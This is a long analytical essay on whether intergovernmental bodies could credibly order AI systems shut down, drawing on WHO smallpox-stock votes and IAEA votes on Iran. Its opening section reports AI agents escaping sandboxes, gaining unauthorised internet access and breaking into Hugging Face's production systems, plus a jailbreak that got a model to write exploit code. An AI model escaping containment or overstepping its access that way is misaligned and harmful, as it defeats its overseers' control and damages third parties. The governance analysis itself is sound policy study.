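# Can Intergovernmental Bodies Credibly Decide Whether Powerful AI Systems Continue or Are Shut Down?

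## What a shutdown decision involves, and who can take one now

A continuation decision determines whether an existing AI system, or the training of a new one, may continue. Companies that build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time) made several such decisions in 2026, and the United States government made one in June. An intergovernmental body is an organisation whose member states make decisions through their representatives. None has the power to make continuation decisions for the whole world. Interest in creating such a body grew during the year, when more than twenty leaders called for an international institution that would convene states once AI crossed set levels of ability.

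Governments vote together on comparable matters, such as the last stocks of smallpox virus, commercial whaling, Iran's nuclear programme and deep-seabed mining. But an AI body would face an unusual difficulty before its first vote, because "shutting down an AI" can mean at least five different acts, which differ considerably in cost and reversibility.

### The kinds of halt

A trained model is a file of numbers called weights. Anyone with a copy of the file and enough computing power can run the model.

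Stopping a training run is the mildest step. Training uses large numbers of chips for weeks or months, and developers save copies of the weights along the way. A company that stops loses time and money, but it can later restart from the last saved copy.

To suspend a deployed model, the developer stops answering users' requests but keeps the weights on its servers. This too is easy to reverse. Withdrawing a model from a market is a narrower, legal step that bars the developer from offering it in a given territory, though the model can keep running elsewhere. The European Commission can require such a withdrawal within the European Union.

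Decommissioning ends a system's operation for good. The developer then either stores the weights or deletes them. Stored weights can be used again, which is useful if researchers want to study the model or the evidence against it turns out to be wrong. It is also dangerous, so someone has to guard the file for as long as it exists. Deletion is final only if every copy is deleted, and an inspector who watches a company erase a file cannot be sure that no other copy exists. Even if every copy is gone, a developer that kept its data and code could train a similar, though not identical, model for roughly the original cost.

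All five steps assume that the developer still controls the weights. Once a company publishes them, anyone can download and run them on their own machines, where the developer cannot switch them off. The developer cannot switch off stolen copies either. The California Government Operations Agency, which proposed emergency powers over AI models in November 2026, acknowledged in its report that models already running on independent outside servers are hard to disable, according to an Arabic-language account, Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*. A body could still press large data centres to stop running such a model, but it could not recall the copies.

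The irreversible acts are deleting the last copy of the weights and letting the weights out, which are at opposite ends of the range. Most of the options between them are expensive but recoverable.

### Who holds the switch in 2026

AI companies currently make most shutdown decisions. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety work after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment in which the company was testing it. In September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models while it strengthened its defences. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company set teams of AI agents to try to break out of their restricted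 environments, fixed the flaws they found and restarted training on 1 October. It announced the restart on 23 October.

OpenAI also halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September after its own researchers raised safety concerns. The company said it had to weigh the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

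The most recent case is Anthropic's, from 30 November. The company delayed pre-training of its next model, the first and largest phase of training, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, presented the delay as a precaution, not a response to any incident. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models and is using the extra six weeks to move technical staff to safety projects and build computing systems that better protect its model weights from theft.

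Anthropic also set itself a 14-day wait between training any model that advances the frontier and using that model in research to make later models more capable. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that Amodei himself recommends 60 to 90 days, and it attributes the shorter wait to pressure from investors and competitors. The company says it will extend the January delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety, which it still judges for itself.

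In each of these halts one company weighed its own evidence, chose the length of the pause and decided when to resume. This limits what the pauses can achieve, though it does not make them insincere. Anthropic calls its delays costly, and there is no reason to doubt it. An article from Fudan University describes a proposal for laboratories in several countries to stop together, subject to verification, because a laboratory that stops alone falls behind its competitors without making the world much safer. Amodei rejects a general stop as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, though he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

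The host state, the state with legal and physical power over the developer or its data centres, can also bring about a shutdown. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, together with Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model with fewer safeguards for a small group of cybersecurity partners. Three days later, a US Department of Commerce directive signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required an export licence before any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, could use either model, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). Anthropic shut both models down for everyone because the order took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The order did not require a shutdown for everyone, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*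 (2026) points out. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

The department's evidence is harder to establish because most of the public account comes from Anthropic, the company that received the order. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the same day as the order, says that the letter contained no specifics and that officials had given the company only verbal evidence of a "jailbreak", a technique for getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives a fuller account. Researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Claude through its cloud service, had found prompts that led Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other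 models, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could reproduce the exploit.

If that is right, the order removed from the market an ability that was already widely available. But Anthropic was testing its own product, with a great deal of money at stake. It also changed the product by training a new classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests), which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Less information is available from the government. In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick refers to an evaluation of "diversion risks". In his public post, which NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reproduces, he credits joint work with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model. Neither statement shows whether the danger had been real and the classifier removed it, or whether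 the department had misjudged the report.

The department was improvising with export law. The executive order on advanced models that President Trump signed the same month created only a voluntary 30-day review, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions*. Lawmakers have since proposed more direct powers. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of Congress introduced on 23 July, would require large developers to be able to throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful models if the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered it, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. California's proposal, which is not binding, would let state officials halt a model immediately on compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe. The state has no such power today, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

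### How fast events move: the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The agents were trying to solve evaluation tasks and escaped their test environment through a weakness in software that was supposed only to fetch code packages.

Hugging Face dates the AI agents' first action it could recover to 02:28 UTC on 9 July, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. The agents reached its production systems on 11 July and had carried out about 17,600 actions by the time it cut off their access on 13 July. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed the attack and said that an autonomous AI agent was behind it, but it did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

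OpenAI did not know either. It contacted Hugging Face that same day to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI, according to Willison's timeline in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company detected suspicious activity inside its own systems on 19 July, then connected it to the breach and took its first containment measures on 20 July. It told the public on 21 July.

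Set a committee of governments against those dates. The intrusion into production systems lasted two days, less time than most international bodies need to call a meeting. For the following week there was nobody to send an order to, because neither the victim nor the developer had worked out which system was responsible. Eleven days passed between the first recovered action and OpenAI's first containment, and it was the victim that stopped the attack, with the help of an open-weight model from China, as Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reports. (An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights, so the same property that makes a model impossible to recall was useful to the defenders here.)

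A vote of governments could hardly have stopped this attack, but it might have settled whether OpenAI could resume testing afterwards, and on what terms. To act faster, an intergovernmental body would have to authorise an official in advance to order a halt, and its members would vote later on whether to keep it in place. Someone would also have to tell that official about the incident. The reporting duty in the AI Kill Switch Act covers only a short list of grave events that occur outside structured testing, so an incident that began inside a test might not have triggered it.

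### What "credible" means

A body that can pass resolutions about AI systems is easy to imagine. Whether anyone should rely on it depends on five questions.

1. Does the body decide in time? Amodei, in an essay on AI policy, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree, who needs a day to say hello. The comparison is apt for an attack that lasts two days. It is less so for a training run that takes months, where a body that meets every few weeks could still act before the end.
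2. Does the decision follow the evidence? Members need test results that they have reason to trust, and different results should be able to produce a different vote. If every member would vote the same way whatever the tests showed, the testing is decoration.
3. Is the decision free of control by interested parties? Such control, known as capture, can work through the members who vote, the permanent staff who write the papers or the experts who supply the facts. The stakes are large: after its stock market debut in November, Anthropic alone was worth around $1.3 trillion.
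4. Do the holders of the system obey? The holder may be a company, its host state or anyone with a copy of the weights. Anthropic complied with the Commerce Department on the day the order arrived, but it is an American company within reach of American courts. An international body would often be addressing a developer whose own government had voted against the halt.
5. Do those affected accept the body's right to decide? This is legitimacy, and it is not the same as obedience. Anthropic switched Fable 5 off and protested as it did so. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a process set out in statute and based on technical facts, and it said that this order did not meet that standard.

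These requirements can conflict. The Commerce Department acted only three days after the launch, and because it moved so quickly, the factual basis of its order is still in dispute. A slower process might have produced better evidence, but it would have left a possibly dangerous model in use for longer.

### What happens if the vote fails

A voting rule's default outcome is what happens if a vote fails or never takes place. It matters at least as much as the size of the required majority, which usually gets more attention.

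In a body with 15 members and a two-thirds rule, a motion needs 10 votes, so any 6 members can block it because only 9 votes remain. Those 6 can keep a system running if halting it requires a motion, or stop it if continuing requires one. In general, any n − q + 1 members can block a motion that needs q out of n votes.

If everyone votes, the first rule stops the system when at least 10 members want a halt, and the second when at least 6 do. The two rules therefore give opposite results when 6 to 9 members want a halt, which is when the body is seriously divided. In those cases, the outcome depends on which rule the drafters chose years earlier.

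Abstentions also help the default if the rule counts all members. Three opponents and three abstentions then block a motion, just as six opponents would. If the rule counts only votes cast, three abstentions leave 12 votes, so a motion needs 8 and blocking it takes 5. A party that benefits from the default also has an easier task, since it needs to win over only six members rather than ten, or keep getting the vote postponed to the next meeting.

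The Fable 5 order made a halt the default, since the controls stayed in place until the department chose to lift them. California's proposed orders would also stay in force during court review unless the developer won an injunction. There is a decent argument for this default in an emergency, because a mistaken suspension can be lifted the next day, while a mistaken release of weights can't be undone. In a body of states, however, it would let six governments with their own AI industries keep a rival's system offline indefinitely. One remedy is to have an official's emergency halt expire after, say, 30 days unless 10 members voted to extend it. After that, six votes could again keep the system running, but could no longer keep it offline.

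## The World Health Assembly and the last smallpox virus stocks

The World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO), has spent thirty years deciding whether to destroy the last known stocks of variola, the virus that causes smallpox. The United States and Russia hold them. The Assembly has declared several times that the two countries should destroy the virus, but each time it has let them keep it longer. Much of the reason is the default outcome (what happens if the Assembly makes no decision), which the Assembly has changed twice.

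Smallpox killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century (Asher 2026, *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab*). A global vaccination campaign wiped it out, and the World Health Assembly declared the world free of it in 1980. Countries then ended almost all smallpox vaccination, and WHO began to supervise the remaining virus, as its *Post-eradication* (2016) describes. Immunity has faded since, so an escape would probably do more harm now than in 1980. By the mid-1980s all known stocks had moved to two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia. The American stock is at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta, and the Russian one is now at Vector, a state virology centre in Siberia. The samples are frozen but would be infectious if thawed correctly.

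### From a fixed date to none

Experts advised destroying the remaining virus stocks before the Assembly considered the matter. *Smallpox eradication* (1999), a report by WHO's permanent staff, records that one expert committee recommended destruction in 1986 and that its successor proposed a deadline of 31 December 1993. That deadline passed after scientists raised concerns about public health and research. The committee then proposed 30 June 1995, but WHO's Executive Board, a smaller group that prepares the Assembly's work, postponed considering the proposal.

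In 1996 the Assembly adopted resolution WHA49.10, which recommended destroying the remaining virus stocks on 30 June 1999 but required the Assembly to take a further decision first. Without that decision, the stocks would remain. The three-year wait was meant to build a broader consensus.

Under WHO's constitution, each state has one vote, and a motion passes with two thirds of the votes cast on important questions and a simple majority on others. On smallpox, though, the Assembly has looked for wording that no state would object to, which mattered because a vote might well have gone against the United States and Russia. In 1998 WHO's staff asked all 191 members for their position. Of the 79 that replied, 74 favoured destruction, one opposed it and four were undecided. Destruction would have passed easily if only those 79 had voted. But 112 members did not reply, and 74 is well short of half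 of 191, so nobody knows how a full vote would have gone.

The Assembly never held one. In May 1999 it adopted resolution WHA52.10, which repeated its view that the stocks should be destroyed but let the two laboratories keep them until 2002 at the latest, subject to a yearly review. In return, all research on the virus would need WHO's agreement and run under its control. According to WHO's *Weekly Epidemiological Record* (1999), the Assembly adopted the resolution because member states disagreed about whether to go ahead with destruction and because, according to recent scientific reviews, researchers could use the live virus to develop antiviral drugs and a safer vaccine.

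The 1999 resolution required a new decision to keep the virus past 2002, whereas the 1996 resolution had required one to destroy it. The two countries holding the virus therefore had to ask the other members for permission to keep it longer.

The extension of the deadline for destroying the virus stocks won approval easily. The September 2001 attacks and the anthrax letters that followed had made governments afraid of smallpox as a weapon, and Frontline's *A virus lives on* (2002) attributes the Assembly's change of course to that fear. When the Executive Board discussed the deadline in January 2002, Japan, previously a leading advocate of destruction, supported the American position. Only China dissented. CBS News reported that China could not block the consensus because it then had no seat on the board. It did have a seat in the full Assembly, which still adopted the extension in May.

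The World Health Assembly's *Smallpox eradication* (2002), resolution WHA55.15, itself gives a more modest reason, that the research programme would not be finished by the end of 2002. It authorised "further, temporary, retention" and named no end date. The Assembly would set one when the research results allowed consensus on the timing. This made retention the default again, more firmly than in 1996, because even choosing a date now required consensus. Any determined state can withhold consensus, including the two that owned the laboratories.

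The next dispute was about what the laboratories could do with the virus in the meantime. The United States had proposed to alter smallpox genetically and to insert smallpox genes into related viruses, and many governments objected when the plans came before the Assembly in 2005. African states proposed 30 June 2010 as a new date for destruction, according to Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries. Lim (2007) writes in *WHA Agrees on “Major Review” of Smallpox Virus Research* that the 2006 Assembly could not agree on any date, mainly because the United States refused. Her report draws on the work of campaigners for destruction and shares their view, but it also includes the other side's statements.

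Members compromised in 2007. Resolution WHA60.1 reaffirmed that the stocks should be destroyed but postponed choosing a date until 2011, after a "major review" of the research. It also barred genetic engineering of the virus and required regular inspections of both laboratories. Thailand wanted WHO to publish the inspection reports in full. The United States wanted sensitive passages removed first. WHO's secretariat agreed with the United States, arguing that terrorists might use the information, and the final resolution provided for redactions.

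The review did not produce the consensus it was meant to prepare. In 2011 the United States and Russia proposed a draft resolution that would have delayed any discussion of a destruction date for another five years. Its twelve sponsors included Ethiopia, Lesotho, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Uganda, which surprised observers because African states had been among the most vocal supporters of destroying the stocks, Third World Network reported. Iran led the opposition. After two days of dispute, members agreed only to return to the subject in three years, according to Medical Xpress' *WHO puts back decision on smallpox virus samples* (2011). In the formal decision, members reaffirmed once more that the stocks should be destroyed and that they needed to reach consensus on when, according to WHO's *Smallpox eradication*, a report to the 2019 Assembly.

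The 2014 Assembly discussed the virus stocks but reached no agreement, so they were again kept. The resolutions of 1999 to 2007 had treated retention as a delay before destruction, but the 2024 Assembly endorsed continued retention for research to help countries prepare for smallpox and respond to mpox, a purpose with no obvious end. Mpox, a related disease, had caused an international emergency in 2022 and caused another in August 2024, three months after the Assembly met. The next review is due in 2029, or sooner if needed, according to the web page of WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*.

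### The committee that decides whether research is finished

Once the Assembly had tied destruction to the progress of research, it mattered who judged that progress. WHO gave the job to the Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research, which it set up under the 1999 resolution. The committee's first task was to establish "what research, if any, must be carried out" so that countries could agree on a destruction date. It also drew up the research plan and the inspection schedule, and it reviews proposals for work on the live virus. The Assembly can reject the committee's advice, whereas some other bodies are nearly bound by their expert commissions.

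The committee's members are scientists and public health experts, and the 1999 resolution called for a limited number from each of WHO's regions. Lim reports that by 2007 critics were complaining that most members and advisers came from rich countries, and that too many had a personal interest in doing smallpox research and in seeing the restrictions loosened. According to Third World Network, South Africa wanted a separate "task team", with broader membership, to evaluate the research and its oversight. The 2007 resolution partly addressed these complaints by asking WHO to review the committee's membership, to include experts from developing countries and to make sure that members had no conflict of interest.

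The committee's dealings with the two laboratories are close in any case, because the laboratories propose the studies that it considers. WHO told the 2025 Assembly that the committee had considered proposals from both at its November 2024 meeting. This closeness has an innocent explanation, because few people have worked with live smallpox virus, and most of them learned to do so at one of the laboratories that hold it or through projects there. The committee would know less without them, but including them means asking some of its members, or their colleagues, whether their own field should end.

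The 2005 dispute shows how this can affect an assembly of states. The American proposals for genetic engineering went to the advisory committee first, so governments received them with its recommendation. Many governments asked for a new review, but Lim writes that WHO's secretariat issued a press release implying that members had approved four of the five proposed lines of research. Members did not think they had approved them, and had to spend the next two years regaining control of the decision.

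WHO brought in outsiders for the major review. The advisory committee first arranged a survey of the published and unpublished research on live virus, and a separate panel, WHO's *Advisory Group of Independent Experts to review the smallpox research programme (AGIES)* (2010), then assessed the programme. The People's Health Movement, a network of health campaigners, delivered its *Statement on Agenda Item 10.2 (D)* to the Executive Board with two other organisations. According to the statement, the review "effectively concluded" that the programme was nearing its end, with little need for new research and the work already done in areas such as sequencing the virus's genome. The campaigners expected the number of approved projects to fall towards zero, and complained that the advisory committee's report for 2011 showed it rising.

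The organisation quoted here wanted the stocks destroyed, and "effectively" is partly its interpretation. Still, the committee had conceded part of the point. Lebanon reminded the 2007 Assembly that the committee no longer considered live virus necessary for sequencing, diagnostic tests or vaccines. That left antiviral drugs as the remaining reason for needing it. By 2019 the committee was divided about whether diagnostic tests needed live virus after all, but it still held that new antivirals did. In a report that WHO prepared in late 2023, the committee again called access to live virus essential and warned that developing and licensing more antivirals would take a long time.

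The two groups of experts therefore disagreed less than the political debate suggested. Both accepted that some goals had been met, but they differed on how many new projects the remaining goals justified. The people closest to the research consistently wanted more projects.

### What each side fears

Supporters of destruction mainly fear an accident or a theft. In January 1999, five of the nine members of WHO's expert committee wanted the stocks destroyed by that June. They agreed that future research on the stocks might be useful, but worried more about an escape. In 2002, China's ambassador, Sha Zukang, called early destruction of the stocks "the only fundamental guarantee" of eradication. Iran said in 2011 that scientists could already make vaccines and antiviral drugs without the live virus, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia, U.S. Get to Keep Smallpox Stocks*.

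Kenya objected for a different reason, telling the 2007 Assembly that keeping the virus for fear of bioterrorism would only encourage others to acquire dangerous viruses too. Several developing countries also objected partly over ownership. Iran proposed that, until destruction, the stocks should count as a global public good under global jurisdiction, with the benefits of the research shared. The 2007 resolution asked WHO to report on who legally owned the strains, which other countries had contributed.

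The United States and Russia answer that the virus may exist elsewhere. Dawn reported in 2011 that they fear some country has secretly kept it as a weapon, and that they want drugs and vaccines ready if it reappears. Because there are no smallpox patients to test drugs on, researchers have to rely on laboratory work with the virus and on animal experiments. Germany, speaking for the European Union, also recommended keeping the stocks in 2007. The two members of the 1999 committee who wanted to keep the stocks argued that scientists cannot know what they might learn from them, and that destroying them would rule out finding out.

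The existence of secret stocks would not settle whether to destroy the official ones. If another country has the virus, destroying the official stocks won't remove the danger, but keeping them helps only to the extent that researchers need live virus to prepare for an attack. The main disagreement is therefore scientific. A government has a reason to keep the virus if it trusts the advisory committee's advice on antivirals, but very little reason if it thinks related viruses would work as well.

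Synthetic biology has since weakened the case for destroying the stocks and strengthened the case for having drugs and vaccines. In 2018 a team led by David Evans, a virologist at the University of Alberta, reported building horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from pieces of DNA ordered from a company. Scientists published the smallpox genome long ago, and if a capable laboratory could build smallpox the same way, destroying the vials in Atlanta and Siberia would no longer guarantee that the virus was gone for good.

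It also weakens the case for retention, though people mention this less often. If researchers can rebuild the virus, destroying the stocks does not rule out future work on it, just as deleting a model's weights does not stop a developer who has kept its data and code from rebuilding it. The loss that the two dissenters feared in 1999 could be reversed, though it would be expensive. WHO's experts had already noted in their 1999 report that laboratories could recover fragments of smallpox DNA from killed virus or preserved tissue, and that many laboratories around the world had such material. They wanted a ban on making the virus's DNA chemically. The People's Health Movement's *Smallpox eradication* describes an advisory group on synthetic biology that WHO convened in 2015. The group took up the question again, and WHO's rules on smallpox DNA now cover its synthesis as well as its distribution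 and handling.

### A broken promise, or a choice kept open

On one reading, the Assembly could not carry out its own decision to destroy the stocks. In 1996 it set a date for destroying them, in 1999 it set a second limit, and in 2007 it scheduled a review, but each passed and the stocks remained. Iran told the 2007 Assembly that "a temporary retention of almost permanent nature" had become the rule and that a minority kept getting its way.

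The complaint is fair about the outcome but imprecise about the cause. The 1996 resolution was a recommendation, and it depended on a second decision that the Assembly never took. The United States and Russia therefore never defied an order to destroy the virus. The Assembly reaffirmed the goal of destruction but left the date to a consensus that the holders could refuse. A state that wanted to keep the virus could postpone its destruction without a majority, and with hardly any argument, by remaining unconvinced.

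On the other reading, the Assembly sensibly kept its options open and got something in return. The inspection record is good evidence for this. WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2000) reports that teams of international experts inspected both laboratories in October 1999 and February 2000, within a year of the first extension. WHO inspected Vector again in September 2023 and the CDC in May 2024. WHO reports that when inspectors returned to the CDC in April 2026, they found nothing that needed immediate correction, though they identified areas to improve and asked for a follow-up plan. It is a considerable achievement that two powers with little trust in each other have let outsiders into such laboratories for a quarter of a century.

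The ban on genetic engineering is even more impressive because it went against both a holder and the expert committee. Although a majority of worried governments could not get the virus destroyed, they could stop a particular use of it. The research has also produced results. American regulators approved the antiviral tecovirimat for smallpox in 2018, and Russia approved its own drug, NIOCH-14, in 2022. Member states agreed in May 2024 that the programme had helped the response to mpox.

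But oversight was limited by the wording of the resolutions. According to Lim, Sandia National Laboratory, part of the US Department of Energy, began experiments that put synthetic smallpox genes into other organisms, and claimed that it did not need WHO's approval because the resolutions did not cover synthetic versions of the virus. Campaigners asked the 2007 Assembly to close this gap explicitly, but it did not. Inspectors also visit only the places where the virus is supposed to be, and they did not find the six forgotten samples in the title of Asher's article, which turned up in an American laboratory.

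Keeping the virus stocks lets the Assembly choose destruction later, but each year also carries some chance of an escape that no later vote could reverse. Nobody knows how large that chance is. If it were a constant one in a thousand per year, the total over thirty years would be about 3%. The three-year wait that members agreed to in 1996 would carry about a tenth of that risk. Members accepted the rest a few years at a time and never voted on the total.

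A choice is open only if some evidence could still change it, and the second reading is weakest on this point. The 1999 resolution kept the virus so that researchers could develop antivirals and better vaccines. Regulators have since approved two antivirals, and the advisory committee responded by recommending more, partly because resistance to tecovirimat had appeared in rare cases of long treatment. That is a sound medical reason, and mpox was a real change in circumstances. Yet success and failure in the research have both been treated as reasons to continue, and it's hard to name a result that would lead the committee to call the work complete.

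The second reading therefore describes the oversight well, while the first is closer to the truth about the virus itself. The expiry date set in 1999 offered the Assembly a way to have both oversight and a say in whether the virus was kept. If it had renewed permission for a few years at a time, and had been willing to vote on each renewal, the United States and Russia would have had to persuade a majority each time with evidence of what the research still needed. But they might also have lost a vote, kept the virus anyway and stopped admitting inspectors.

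## The International Atomic Energy Agency and Iran

A government that loses a vote can stop letting inspectors in. Iran did this in 2025, after the Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found it in breach of its obligations and Israel and the United States then bombed its nuclear sites. The IAEA, founded in 1957, promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Leaders who want an international authority over AI cite the IAEA as a model more often than any other body, mostly because of its inspectors.

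In the agency's checks, known as safeguards, inspectors visit nuclear sites, measure the material there and compare it with the government's records. Iran ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970 (Congressional Research Service, *Iran's Nuclear Program*, 2019). The treaty requires every member without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on its nuclear material.

### How a breach reaches the Security Council

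The 35-member Board decides whether a state is in breach. The full membership meets only once a year, as the General Conference. Under the IAEA's Statute, its founding treaty, the outgoing Board designates the ten states most advanced in nuclear technology, plus the most advanced state in any of eight world regions that those ten leave out. These 13 designated members serve one year and are usually the same states each year. The General Conference elects the other 22 members by regional quota. They serve two years and cannot stand again immediately.

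States with large nuclear industries therefore sit on the Board almost permanently. They know the technology, but they have the most to lose from strict rules. An AI body that copied the formula would reserve its first seats for the countries that host the leading developers. *A Long and Tiresome Journey*, Mayhew's history of the Board's composition, reports that developing countries have argued over the distribution of seats since before the agency existed. The Board has grown from 23 members to 35, but in September 2026, 12 of the agency's member states still belonged to no regional group and so could not sit on it.

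Each Board member has one vote and none has a veto. A simple majority of those "present and voting" can find a state in breach and report it to the United Nations Security Council. This is a lower threshold than the two-thirds majority the Board needs to set the size of the agency's budget, or that the General Conference needs to suspend a member or amend the Statute.

When inspectors find a breach, they report it to the Director General, the head of the agency's staff, who must pass the report to the Board. If the Board agrees, it must call on the state to correct the breach and must inform all members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. If the state still does not comply within a reasonable time, the Board can cut off the agency's technical assistance and ask for the return of materials that the agency or its members supplied. The General Conference can suspend the state's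 membership rights.

The agency cannot close a plant, seize uranium or impose a fine. It can stop helping a state, but a state that built its plants without that help loses little. The Board's strongest threat is therefore to refer the state to the Security Council, which can impose binding sanctions.

### Six votes on Iran

The Board has twice found Iran in non-compliance, the formal term for a breach, and each time it reported Iran to the Security Council only later. The table shows the main votes.

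| Date | For | Against | Abstaining | Main decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2005 | 22 | 1 | 12 | Found Iran in non-compliance |
| February 2006 | 27 | 3 | 5 | Reported Iran to the Security Council |
| June 2025 | 19 | 3 | 11 | Found Iran in non-compliance again |
| November 2025 | 19 | 3 | 12 | Told Iran to account for its enriched uranium |
| June 2026 | 21 | 3 | 10 | Repeated the demand |
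| September 2026 | 23 | 3 | 8 | Reported Iran to the Security Council |

The Board meets in private, so news reports usually get the vote count from diplomats. AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025) and TASS's *IAEA Board of Governors passes anti-Iranian revolution* give the same count for the June 2025 resolution. TASS quotes the figures from Russia's envoy, Mikhail Ulyanov, who voted against the resolution. The official text of the June 2026 resolution, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), gives the count in a footnote.

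Ulyanov complained that the June 2025 resolution lacked "wide and convincing support". Whether he is right depends on how one counts abstentions. The agency treats members that abstain as not voting, so the result was 19 to 3, or 86% in favour. But those 19 votes came from only 54% of the whole Board. If the Board had needed two thirds of all 35 members, or 24 votes, only the 2006 resolution would have passed, and the 2026 referral would have failed by one vote.

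Still, every resolution in the table would have passed even if all the abstainers had voted no. The rules would allow a resolution to pass with much less support. With 24 members present and 3 opposed, 4 votes in favour would be enough.

Paraguay and Venezuela could not vote in June 2025, and Venezuela could not take part in June 2026 either, according to Reuters (2026). They probably owed contributions, since the Statute removes the vote of a member that is two years behind. If an AI body had the same rule, members that fell behind on their dues would lose their vote on shutdown decisions, which would mostly affect poorer states.

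Iran objects more to who sits on the Board than to how the Board counts votes. After the November 2025 vote, the Iranian Foreign Ministry (2025) accused the sponsors, the United States, Britain, France and Germany, of exploiting their numerical dominance. There is some support for this in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), which lists 13 other co-sponsors of the September 2026 resolution, none of them in Africa or the Middle East. But the sponsors could not have won with Western votes alone, and votes in favour rose by four between June 2025 and September 2026.

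Russia and China abstained in September 2005 and voted to report Iran in February 2006, but they opposed all four resolutions of 2025 and 2026. Their opposition did not change the outcome on the Board, but it was decisive in the Security Council, where both have a veto.

The process was also slow. Between June 2020 and November 2024 the Board passed five resolutions asking Iran to cooperate over nuclear material at undeclared sites. It found non-compliance only in June 2025 and then took 15 months to report it, because the Statute requires a report but sets no deadline. In June 2026 the Board was still saying that it stood ready to address the report's "timing and content". A delay gives a state time to comply and diplomats time to negotiate, which makes sense for a dispute over old uranium traces. A delay would be much harder to justify for an AI system that its developer could copy or release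 in the meantime.

### Where the facts came from

The Board relied on three kinds of evidence: the agency's own measurements, Iran's declarations and intelligence from other governments.

For declared material, inspectors use a form of bookkeeping. They start with the stock at the last check, add what has come in, subtract what has gone out, and compare the result with what they find:

Material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

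Small differences are normal because every measurement has some error, but a large one needs an explanation. Cameras and seals help inspectors tell whether anyone has moved material between visits. The method works because uranium does not multiply or disappear, so a cylinder that has left one building must be somewhere else.

A government can leave a hidden plant out of its nuclear records, so inspectors also wipe surfaces at suspicious places and send the samples to laboratories. They have found traces of processed uranium at several places in Iran where the government had declared no nuclear work. The Board of the IAEA (2025) complained in its resolution of 12 June that Iran had given no technically credible explanation for the traces and had been "sanitizing locations". Iran maintained that it had declared everything it was required to declare.

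Intelligence supplied by other governments has caused the most dispute. In 2005 the United States showed the agency documents that it said came from a laptop smuggled out of Iran. They described work on high explosives, a missile warhead and uranium conversion. Iran called them forgeries. The agency could not settle the dispute by confronting Iran with the documents, because the governments that supplied them restricted what it could share, and Iranian experts could not fully examine what they were asked to rebut. The agency also had good reason to be careful with such intelligence after the 2003 dispute over Iraq's weapons.

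The agency tried to corroborate the documents by comparing them with other evidence. In a November 2011 report, its then Director General, Yukiya Amano, drew on more than a thousand pages of documents, information from more than ten member states, and the agency's own interviews, satellite images and purchase records. He judged the information credible overall because the sources agreed on technical details, people, organisations and dates. This is a reasonable test, but its strength depends on whether the sources were independent, since governments that share intelligence can repeat the same mistake.

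Iran and the agency agreed in 2007 on a plan to settle the remaining questions, and the Congressional Research Service reports that it resolved most of them. The questions about "possible military dimensions" stayed open until Amano's final assessment in December 2015. He concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to building a bomb before the end of 2003 and had continued some work afterwards, but that none of the work had gone beyond feasibility studies and acquiring certain skills. The finding was more limited than many of Iran's accusers expected, and it took about a decade to reach.

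A second set of documents was easier to check. In 2018 Israel took an archive of nuclear files from a warehouse in Tehran and later gave the agency access to them. Inspectors could visit places identified in the files and take samples, so the main evidence was the laboratory results rather than the Israeli tip. But governments choose which rivals to inform on, so the agency may end up with accurate findings about one state and none about another.

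### Sanctions, the veto and the return of sanctions

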